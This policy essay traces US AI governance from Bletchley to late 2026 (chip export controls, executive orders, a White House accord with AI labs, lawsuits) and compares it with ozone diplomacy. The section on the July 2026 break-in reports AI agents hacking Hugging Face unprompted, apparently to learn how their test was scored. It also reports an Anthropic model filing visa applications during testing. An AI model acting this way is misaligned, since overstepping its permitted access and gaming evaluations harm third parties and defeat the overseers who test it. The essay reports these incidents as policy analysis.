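The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, produced a declaration endorsed by the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and to write national policies, which they accepted might differ. The declaration contained no numbers, deadlines or penalties. At the summit, the United States and Britain each announced a government institute for testing models.

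A month later Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department was setting up the American institute, spoke at a defence conference at the Reagan presidential library. She said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Nobody in the administration seems to have found the two positions inconsistent, and Raimondo ran both the testing programme and the export controls.

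American diplomats then took the voluntary approach to the United Nations. They drafted a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and gathered more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Its firmest passage called on governments and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution did not cover military uses, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

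Washington avoided legal commitments with one exception. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty. The convention requires members to ensure that AI does not undermine those values, but it exempts national security and gives each government considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. It also sets no ceiling on compute or capability, so it would not have stopped anyone from training any particular model. The Senate has never approved it.

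Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to build a stable framework for governing it internationally. He told intelligence agencies to give high priority to protecting American AI firms from foreign spies, and asked the testing institute to test frontier models before release if their developers volunteered them. An accompanying framework barred federal agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These prohibitions were firm, but they applied only to the government, and a later president could change them.

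Biden's officials had reasons to go slowly on stronger measures. Governments had no agreed way to test whether a model was dangerous, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But in the ozone talks, American officials first proposed nearly eliminating ozone-depleting chemicals while the science was still unsettled, then bargained down. Biden's officials never proposed an opening figure for AI.

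### Chip controls under both presidents

The most forceful American policy on AI was in place before the Bletchley summit. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on chip exports three weeks later.

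US export controls on AI chips work because few firms make the chips that train large models, and most of those firms depend on American designs, software or machinery. US export law also covers chips made abroad with that technology, so the US government can require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan.

| Date | President | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the tools for making them, to China |
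| October 2023 | Biden | Tighter limits catch chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had altered to stay just under the 2022 thresholds |
| December 2024 | Biden | Controls extend to the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and 140 more companies go on a list of restricted buyers |
| January 2025 | Biden | The "diffusion" rule caps exports of chips to most countries, exempts 18 close allies, and covers the weights of the most capable closed models |
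| April to August 2025 | Trump | Washington blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| May 2025 | Trump | The Commerce Department drops the diffusion rule two days before companies must comply |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump | Approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government |
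| November 2026 | Trump | A new licence rule targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries |

The diffusion rule was the closest any American government came to an international ceiling on compute. It limited how many chips most of the world could buy but did not limit American companies. In one respect it resembled the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because a country could win a larger allowance by reaching an agreement with Washington. But the conditions concerned security and keeping chips away from China. No country could qualify for more chips by limiting what its own laboratories built, and China could not qualify for any. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country outside the treaty could escape the trade restrictions by accepting the same cuts as everyone else.

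Supporters and critics of Trump's decisions to sell chips to China both argued for American dominance in AI, though many in Congress see the sales as a retreat from it. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI until 2026, defended such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers using American hardware and to deny revenue to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. His critics answered that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power above all, so each chip sold to them narrowed the American lead. Sacks gave more weight to other countries' dependence on American technology, and his critics to the lead.

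The rule of November 2026 moved back towards denying China computing power. Controls on shipments to China do not cover Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, because renting involves no import. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before they export advanced American chips to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the requirement differently, saying that a licence is needed where a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

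Domestic politics partly explained the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, had helped shape the White House's approach to China, and an alleged espionage scandal around the company had strengthened members of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

### Paris and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, merges this with the order of 23 January in its policy database and describes everything done under Biden's order as revoked at once. In fact, Trump used the 23 January order to tell his advisers to review those actions and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, "as appropriate", any that stood in the way of dominance. The testing institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

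In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. Britain also refused, but its officials' complaint was that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

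The statement was not binding, so in rejecting it Washington went further than opposing binding limits. Biden's diplomats used to write voluntary texts of this kind.

Trump's order had also asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it in July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises its three parts: faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres, and "international AI diplomacy and security". Trump signed three orders alongside it, one of which set up a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad.

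As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, groups of companies submit proposals to the programme within 90 days of a public call. The government gives the selected proposals priority status, and a committee chaired by the secretary of state coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. The State Department, which lobbied foreign governments in 1987 to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, now helps to finance their purchases of American AI.

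The plan does address danger. The White House told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, support research into how models arrive at their outputs, and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It also wanted to work with allies to enforce chip controls more strongly. However, it objected to international efforts that promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or cultural agendas at odds with American values.

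China published its own plan three days later. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* contrasts the American plan, which covered industry, infrastructure and exports, with the Chinese one, which was mostly about international governance, standards and norms. This difference does not establish that China would accept binding limits. A government that is behind has an obvious interest in international rules for the leader, and it can announce support for cooperation without giving up much.

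### The United Nations and New Delhi

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The rejection was broad, since the UN was then setting up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments on AI, neither of which had any power to regulate.

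But a day earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. This is the only time he proposed that the United States lead other countries in stopping a catastrophic misuse of technology. The limits would apply to biological weapons, which governments had already banned in the 1970s, and not to AI.

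The United States acted on its objection in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of the scientific panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour. In the ozone talks, international scientific assessments had helped the American case, and American scientists had done much of the work on them.

The Indian government held the next summit that month in New Delhi, where Kratsios repeated, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 others. This was only a small change from Paris, because the declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned with spreading the benefits of AI, which a country that sells AI has little reason to oppose. The administration will sign statements about adoption and growth, but it turns down anything that might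 give an international body authority over what American companies build.

### Rules at home

The administration has also worked to keep binding limits out of American law. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), writing that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal standard that would override state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

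Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, so the president's order had the immediate effect of putting pressure on the states, where binding American rules on frontier AI existed. California had passed a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

The order's strongest objection, that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules, is reasonable. Du Pont and other American firms made a similar argument about CFCs when they asked for international limits instead of purely national ones. But firms facing a patchwork of rules can ask for a single strict rule as easily as a weak one, and the rule Trump asked for was "minimally burdensome."

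By the summer of 2026 the administration was more worried about what AI models could do. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI made the country stronger but also raised "new national security considerations". He assigned the National Security Agency to decide, using secret tests, when a model's hacking ability made it a "covered frontier model". He also told agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners, some of which run critical infrastructure, would use the early access to strengthen their defences.

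The threshold in Biden's reporting rule was a number of computing operations, which is a weak guide to what a model can do, whereas the new one depends on tested ability. Officials would also get to use the model rather than read a company's account of it. But the new arrangement is voluntary and measures only cyber capability, and Trump added a clause stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

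The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's purposes as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure, and keeping the United States the global leader in AI innovation.

### The president's statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced as the start of a new era (*President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The same day the White House presented an accord with AI companies. Vance praised working with them as an alternative to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence'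 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) names Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Trump wanted it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had given no details of its powers or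 of any oversight.

Early in November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This was a change from "hoax", since accepting guardrails implied that the danger was real. American officials had attached the same condition to CFC controls in 1987, that restraint at home should not give competitors abroad an advantage. The Reagan administration pursued it by asking those competitors to accept the same restraint, which Trump did not do.

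On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that its "bad elements" needed very careful management. Reports differ on his next sentence. In Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same words, taken from notes shared among White House reporters. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) instead has "globalist regulation".

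The difference matters because "globalist" would confine the objection to rules made abroad and leave room for strong American ones, while "robust" would rule out strong rules of any kind. The evidence slightly favours "robust", though the two words could easily be confused in a noisy hall. In both versions he also opposed anything meant "to control and stifle" the technology, and a binding limit on frontier AI would at least control it.

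Trump announced no new order or bill in his speech and withdrew no particular rule. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the speech with that of China's president, Xi Jinping, who called for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned against regulation within days of his own Commerce Department's rule on access to chips. His administration does not object to regulating AI when the purpose is to hold back China.

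### What changed between the two presidents

The largest change was in how officials talked about AI's dangers and about other countries. Biden's government signed a warning of catastrophic harm and drafted resolutions for other countries to join. Trump's government treated most such texts as threats, at least until 2026, when hacking by AI became hard to dismiss. At home, it ended the requirement to report on the largest models. It also dropped the diffusion rule, which its officials thought insulted friendly countries and would push them towards Chinese suppliers.

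Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and used export controls to that end. Under both, the government tested frontier models before release only when companies agreed. Neither president asked Congress to license frontier models or proposed an international cap on training.

The changes in AI policy followed an election, and Trump made them within weeks of taking office. The size of the American lead explains little about them. Biden's measures were easy to undo because they rested largely on executive action. Reagan's officials did not have that freedom on ozone, because Congress had made protecting the ozone layer a legal duty ten years before the Montreal Protocol.

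### The officials' reasons

Biden's officials feared that China would use advanced chips to modernise its military, design weapons and monitor its own people. They also believed that a country at the frontier of AI would have more influence over how everyone else used it, so they saw American leadership as useful for safety as well as for power.

Trump's officials share the security concern and add others. Rubio spoke of prosperity as well as defence. Sacks, introducing the plan, spoke of putting American workers at the centre and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI". Trump wanted systems free of "ideological bias", by which he meant political views that governments and companies had been building into models. Vance argued in Paris that when large companies ask for safety rules, the public should ask whether those rules mainly protect the companies from smaller rivals. Kratsios distrusted international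 bodies because he thought bureaucracies would slow the spread of a useful technology, and because authoritarian governments would have a say in them.

Some of these concerns are well founded. Large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and CFC producers stood to gain billions from limits that raised their prices. Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards on surveillance technology. Another argument, that the United States has to win the AI race before anyone can write good rules, depends on claims about that race.

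No single offer would address all of these reasons. An agreement that bound China equally, and that inspectors could verify, would largely address the worry that restraint would let China catch up. The worry about large firms concerns how rules are written, so careful drafting could reduce it. The objection to international authority is harder to satisfy. Reagan accepted a treaty whose members could outvote the United States and tighten the treaty's limits. An administration that rejects "global governance" on principle would turn down such a clause even if China had already signed.

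## Whether the pressures behind US ozone policy exist for AI

Reagan's government was no more inclined to regulate than Trump's is, but it accepted binding cuts in CFCs because a court was waiting for a decision, the largest manufacturer had stopped opposing limits, White House economists had found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and officials in two agencies had spent years making the case. The alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had also caught the public's attention. By December 2026, most of these pressures had some counterpart in AI policy, but the counterparts were generally weaker. The roles of industry and government had also reversed, with companies asking for limits and the government refusing.

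### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim was probably to find out how the test was scored.

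Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate and that developers do not correct the behaviour in the meantime. It is also hard to refute, because the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not show that one was impossible.

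The ozone hole was a large harm that came back every spring, and anyone with the right instrument could measure it. The break-in was a single, small harm, and outsiders needed OpenAI's records to work out why it happened. Its cause was clearer, though, and OpenAI accepted that its own agents were responsible and called the attack a "warning shot". In 1987 Hodel's side could still argue that nobody had proved what CFCs were doing to the ozone layer outside Antarctica.

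Amodei wrote that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. This prompted the first action of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The incidents therefore led the government to act, but only to ask for information.

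### Companies asking for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, agreed with him. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

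By "pacing" Amodei meant giving companies time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so. He did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
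- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what those governments do.

Companies have acted only on access for evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR staff such access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Both companies can remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

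Anthropic also wanted legislation. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build its own successors. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

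| | Du Pont, 1986–87 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | An international freeze | A national testing law with power to block models, a limit on pace, then coordination abroad |
| What the US government wanted | Cuts of half | Voluntary audits |
| Competitors it worried about | Factories in countries outside the treaty | Developers in authoritarian countries |
| What it could sell under the limits | Substitutes at two to six times the price of CFCs | Much the same models, later |

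Du Pont's shift helped a policy that was already under way. Anthropic's support had no such policy to help, because the company asked for more than the government wanted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes the man who voiced that support as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters.

Critics doubted Amodei's motives, as European officials had doubted Du Pont's. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. These are fair reasons to want someone else to write the rules, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary. The CFC limits were justified even though Du Pont stood to gain from them.

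A better reason for doubt is that restraint would cost the AI companies far more than it cost Du Pont, which could expect to sell a more expensive product in a protected market. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Basu reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

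OpenAI halted the release of a new model in late September over safety concerns, and Altman said the company would delay its share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. But the day after the halt, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems.

The companies could slow down whenever they liked, as Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but each fears that the others will not. They also cannot easily make a deal among themselves. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. CFC makers avoided this problem because governments set the quotas.

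### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) found that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

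Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. But its text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei called the accord a start. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

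The accord's checks resemble those on company accounts, which also use internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But under the accord each company writes the standard for its own auditor, whereas financial auditors apply rules that someone else wrote, and the law punishes false accounts. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking.

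The accord changes little for a company worried that its rivals will race ahead, because none of its steps limits what anyone may build. Du Pont's proposed freeze was mild, but it would have capped the output of every producer that joined.

### State laws and lawsuits

An AI company would share Shultz's fear of strict controls at home and none abroad only if a state or a court were close to imposing such controls.

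State laws do not yet do that. California's law on frontier AI carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a company that meets the law's reporting requirements can still build and release any model it likes. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Trump has responded by challenging such laws, whereas Shultz sought common rules with other countries.

Two lawsuits could do more. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges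 it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The nonprofits are citing the AI companies' own warnings against them, a method that worked on ozone. But the EPA's warnings mattered because the Clean Air Act required it to act on them. The AI companies have no such duty under federal law, and the nonprofits rely on California's general rules against unfair business practices. A judge would have to interpret those rules very broadly to halt an industry.

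California's case looks more likely to succeed, since it concerns one company and an attack that took place. If it succeeds, OpenAI might face penalties or conditions, and other companies would be more careful. Neither case requires anyone in the federal government to decide whether frontier AI needs limits, unlike the 1986 court order, which required the EPA to make that decision about CFCs.

But if the nonprofits did win a halt, American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones carried on, as Shultz feared. The American companies would then have good reason to ask for an international agreement, or for Congress to overturn the ruling, which might be quicker. The ozone suit took 18 months to produce a court timetable. At that pace, the new cases would get one in the spring of 2028.

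### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that AI decided few contests other than some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well while the industry's groups did poorly, and thought strong legislation was much more likely than before.

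The balance of power will be much the same as in 1987, when Democrats had just retaken the Senate, already held the House and faced a Republican president. Congress's pressure on Reagan had force because the EPA was already under orders to decide whether to regulate, so he could have faced regulation even if he had vetoed a bill.

A veto in 2027 would leave the country with no federal limit on frontier AI, which is what Trump says he wants. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override it. The parties united in 2025 to protect state AI laws, but agreeing on new rules is harder than leaving the states' rules in place.

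Without Trump's signature, the new majority can call executives and officials to testify, demand documents and refuse to pass a federal standard that overrides state laws. It can also attach AI rules to bills that Trump needs, such as the budget. He might find it hardest to veto a bill that wrote the accord's steps into law, because he signed a text that suggests doing so. Such a law would make the audits compulsory without limiting what companies could build. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, so members who want an international limit can only press the president to seek one.

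### Officials for and against limits

Benedick had the authority to negotiate, Thomas to regulate and Shultz to take a dispute to the president, and all three wanted a strong treaty. The officials closest to AI policy in late 2026 mostly advocate voluntary measures. They include Kratsios, who attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines, and Vance.

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are harder to categorize. Clayton, its chair, once headed the agency that regulates American stock markets, so he is familiar with company audits. Andrew Ferguson, one of his three deputies, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as the force's leaders. Another deputy, Scott Kupor, spent years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their demand for incident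 reports and their December deadlines are firmer than anything the administration did in 2025, but they are still voluntary.

The most prominent advocates of binding limits work outside the administration. They include Amodei and Heck, and the leaders of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI. *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes the campaign (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm from AI. Environmental groups pushed for binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had allies at the EPA who could write a rule, whereas the government's testers of AI models cannot block a release.

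An outsider might have missed the ozone officials too, because they had cleared their proposal at staff level months before Gigot objected. A similar group could be working on AI now, but it would have no equivalent of the 1977 law to act under, and there is no sign that a cabinet member of Shultz's standing supports such an effort.

### What limits would cost and save

Moore's estimate of 100 to 1 relied on measurable links between CFCs, ozone, ultraviolet light and skin cancer. An economist making the same calculation for AI has to start by guessing the probability of catastrophe.

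In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate what reducing that risk is worth. He started from the value people already put on reducing risks to their lives. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. He also noted that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Jones concluded that over a wide range of assumptions it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, over $300 billion, on reducing AI risk. Unlike the ozone estimates, his result does not depend on counting people not yet born.

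Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. If each of 340 million Americans faces a 1 per cent risk of death and a life is valued at $10 million, removing the whole risk would be worth $34 trillion. Spending $300 billion a year for twenty years costs $6 trillion, ignoring discounting. That is easily worthwhile if it halves the risk, a benefit of $17 trillion, but not if it removes only a tenth, a benefit of $3.4 trillion. American efforts alone might well fall in the lower range if developers elsewhere carried on. On ozone, the EPA thought American limits alone would bring more than a third of the treaty's net benefit.

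Jones was estimating the cost of research and precautions. Limiting development would also mean going without whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he had weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction and found that the answer depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich. It also depends on how much AI improves medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay would mean more deaths as well as less income, and people might reasonably accept more risk to get the cures sooner.

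Moore's figures mattered because he worked in the White House and the cabinet had to answer him. Trump publicly argues for AI by citing growth and the lead over China, and his cabinet does not have to defend either argument when a professor publishes a working paper.

### No cheap substitute

Any safe chemical that kept food cold would suit refrigerator makers. If a refrigerator held half a pound of CFC-12, then at the prices Du Pont gave the EPA's experts, its manufacturer would pay $1 to $2 for the replacement instead of 35 cents, on a machine that sold for hundreds of dollars. Because companies could switch at that price, governments at Montreal gave up very little.

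Buyers of frontier AI pay for ability, which a limit would cap. Older models are a partial substitute. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may not need a newer model, and a limit set at today's level would let it keep the one it has. The limit would hurt scientists with harder problems, investors, and governments that want an advantage over a rival. For those governments, an older model is not a substitute, because its military value depends on the rival not having a better one.

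The equivalent of Du Pont's replacement would be a frontier model that does the same work without the danger. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Even if that works, it will be hard to prove. Chemists could measure how much chlorine a new refrigerant would carry into the stratosphere, but nobody has a test that shows how a model will behave in situations its makers did not try.

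Regulation might still help produce the substitute, as it did for CFCs. If a company could not release a model until evaluators had passed it, it would have a strong reason to pay for safety research, which is a good argument for the blocking power Heck asked for. But in 1987 the chemical companies already knew what to make and were waiting for a price that justified making it, while AI companies would be searching for a substitute without knowing whether they would find one.

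A cheap substitute also makes an agreement easier to keep. Once the new refrigerants were on sale, countries had little reason to cheat, and the members of the Montreal Protocol could move on to a complete phase-out. A limit on AI would probably become harder to keep over time, because better chips and training methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. More companies and governments could then afford to break the limit.

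## The argument for winning the AI race before making rules

If limits on AI get harder to keep as the technology gets cheaper, one response is to postpone them until one country is far enough ahead to enforce them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei defended most of the same steps in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, though he has since changed his mind about one of them. The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the strategy the "entente", and that others privately call it "crush China". Tegmark thinks it would damage American security.

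The argument rests on five claims:

- Advanced AI will decide which states dominate the others.
- China will not hold back if the United States does.
- The United States can keep its lead.
- A lead gives the leader time to make AI safe.
- The winner can then set rules that other countries will accept.

Trump shares the concern about the lead but has not promised that rules would follow. Two days after the heads of the main laboratories asked for a slower pace, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Aschenbrenner and Amodei want victory partly for safety, so their argument is the one to test.

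### Whether AI will decide the balance of power

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage that a lead in AI could bring to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition and the Iraqi army were roughly similar in size, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to bring a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 or 30. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

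Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, replies in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence "is not a given". Progress may depend on breakthroughs nobody has made yet, or run into bottlenecks. If AI strengthens armies gradually, a country a year behind can still defend itself, and no country wins the race.

Events in 2026 have supported Aschenbrenner's view of how fast AI would improve. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. It is still unclear how fast an army could use the results, since someone has to build the drones and interceptors. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will automate the factories too, but that is also a prediction.

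Amodei is less certain that AI could defeat a nuclear power, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. A government does not need to be sure he is right to act on this reasoning, which is reasonable and applies equally to the Chinese government.

### Whether China would hold back

Amodei wrote in January that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He argued that AI was too valuable and that nobody had a way to enforce restraint. He is probably right about one-sided restraint. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) favour more talks between the two governments but agree that neither is ready to slow down.

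The case for winning first needs the stronger claim that China would keep going even if the United States stopped and each could check on the other. Aschenbrenner argues for this, calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He points out that in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each still had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred secret ones would have made little difference. An agreement to have no warheads would be far less stable, because the first country to cheat would have a monopoly. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way, since a secret programme lasting a few months might produce a decisive advantage.

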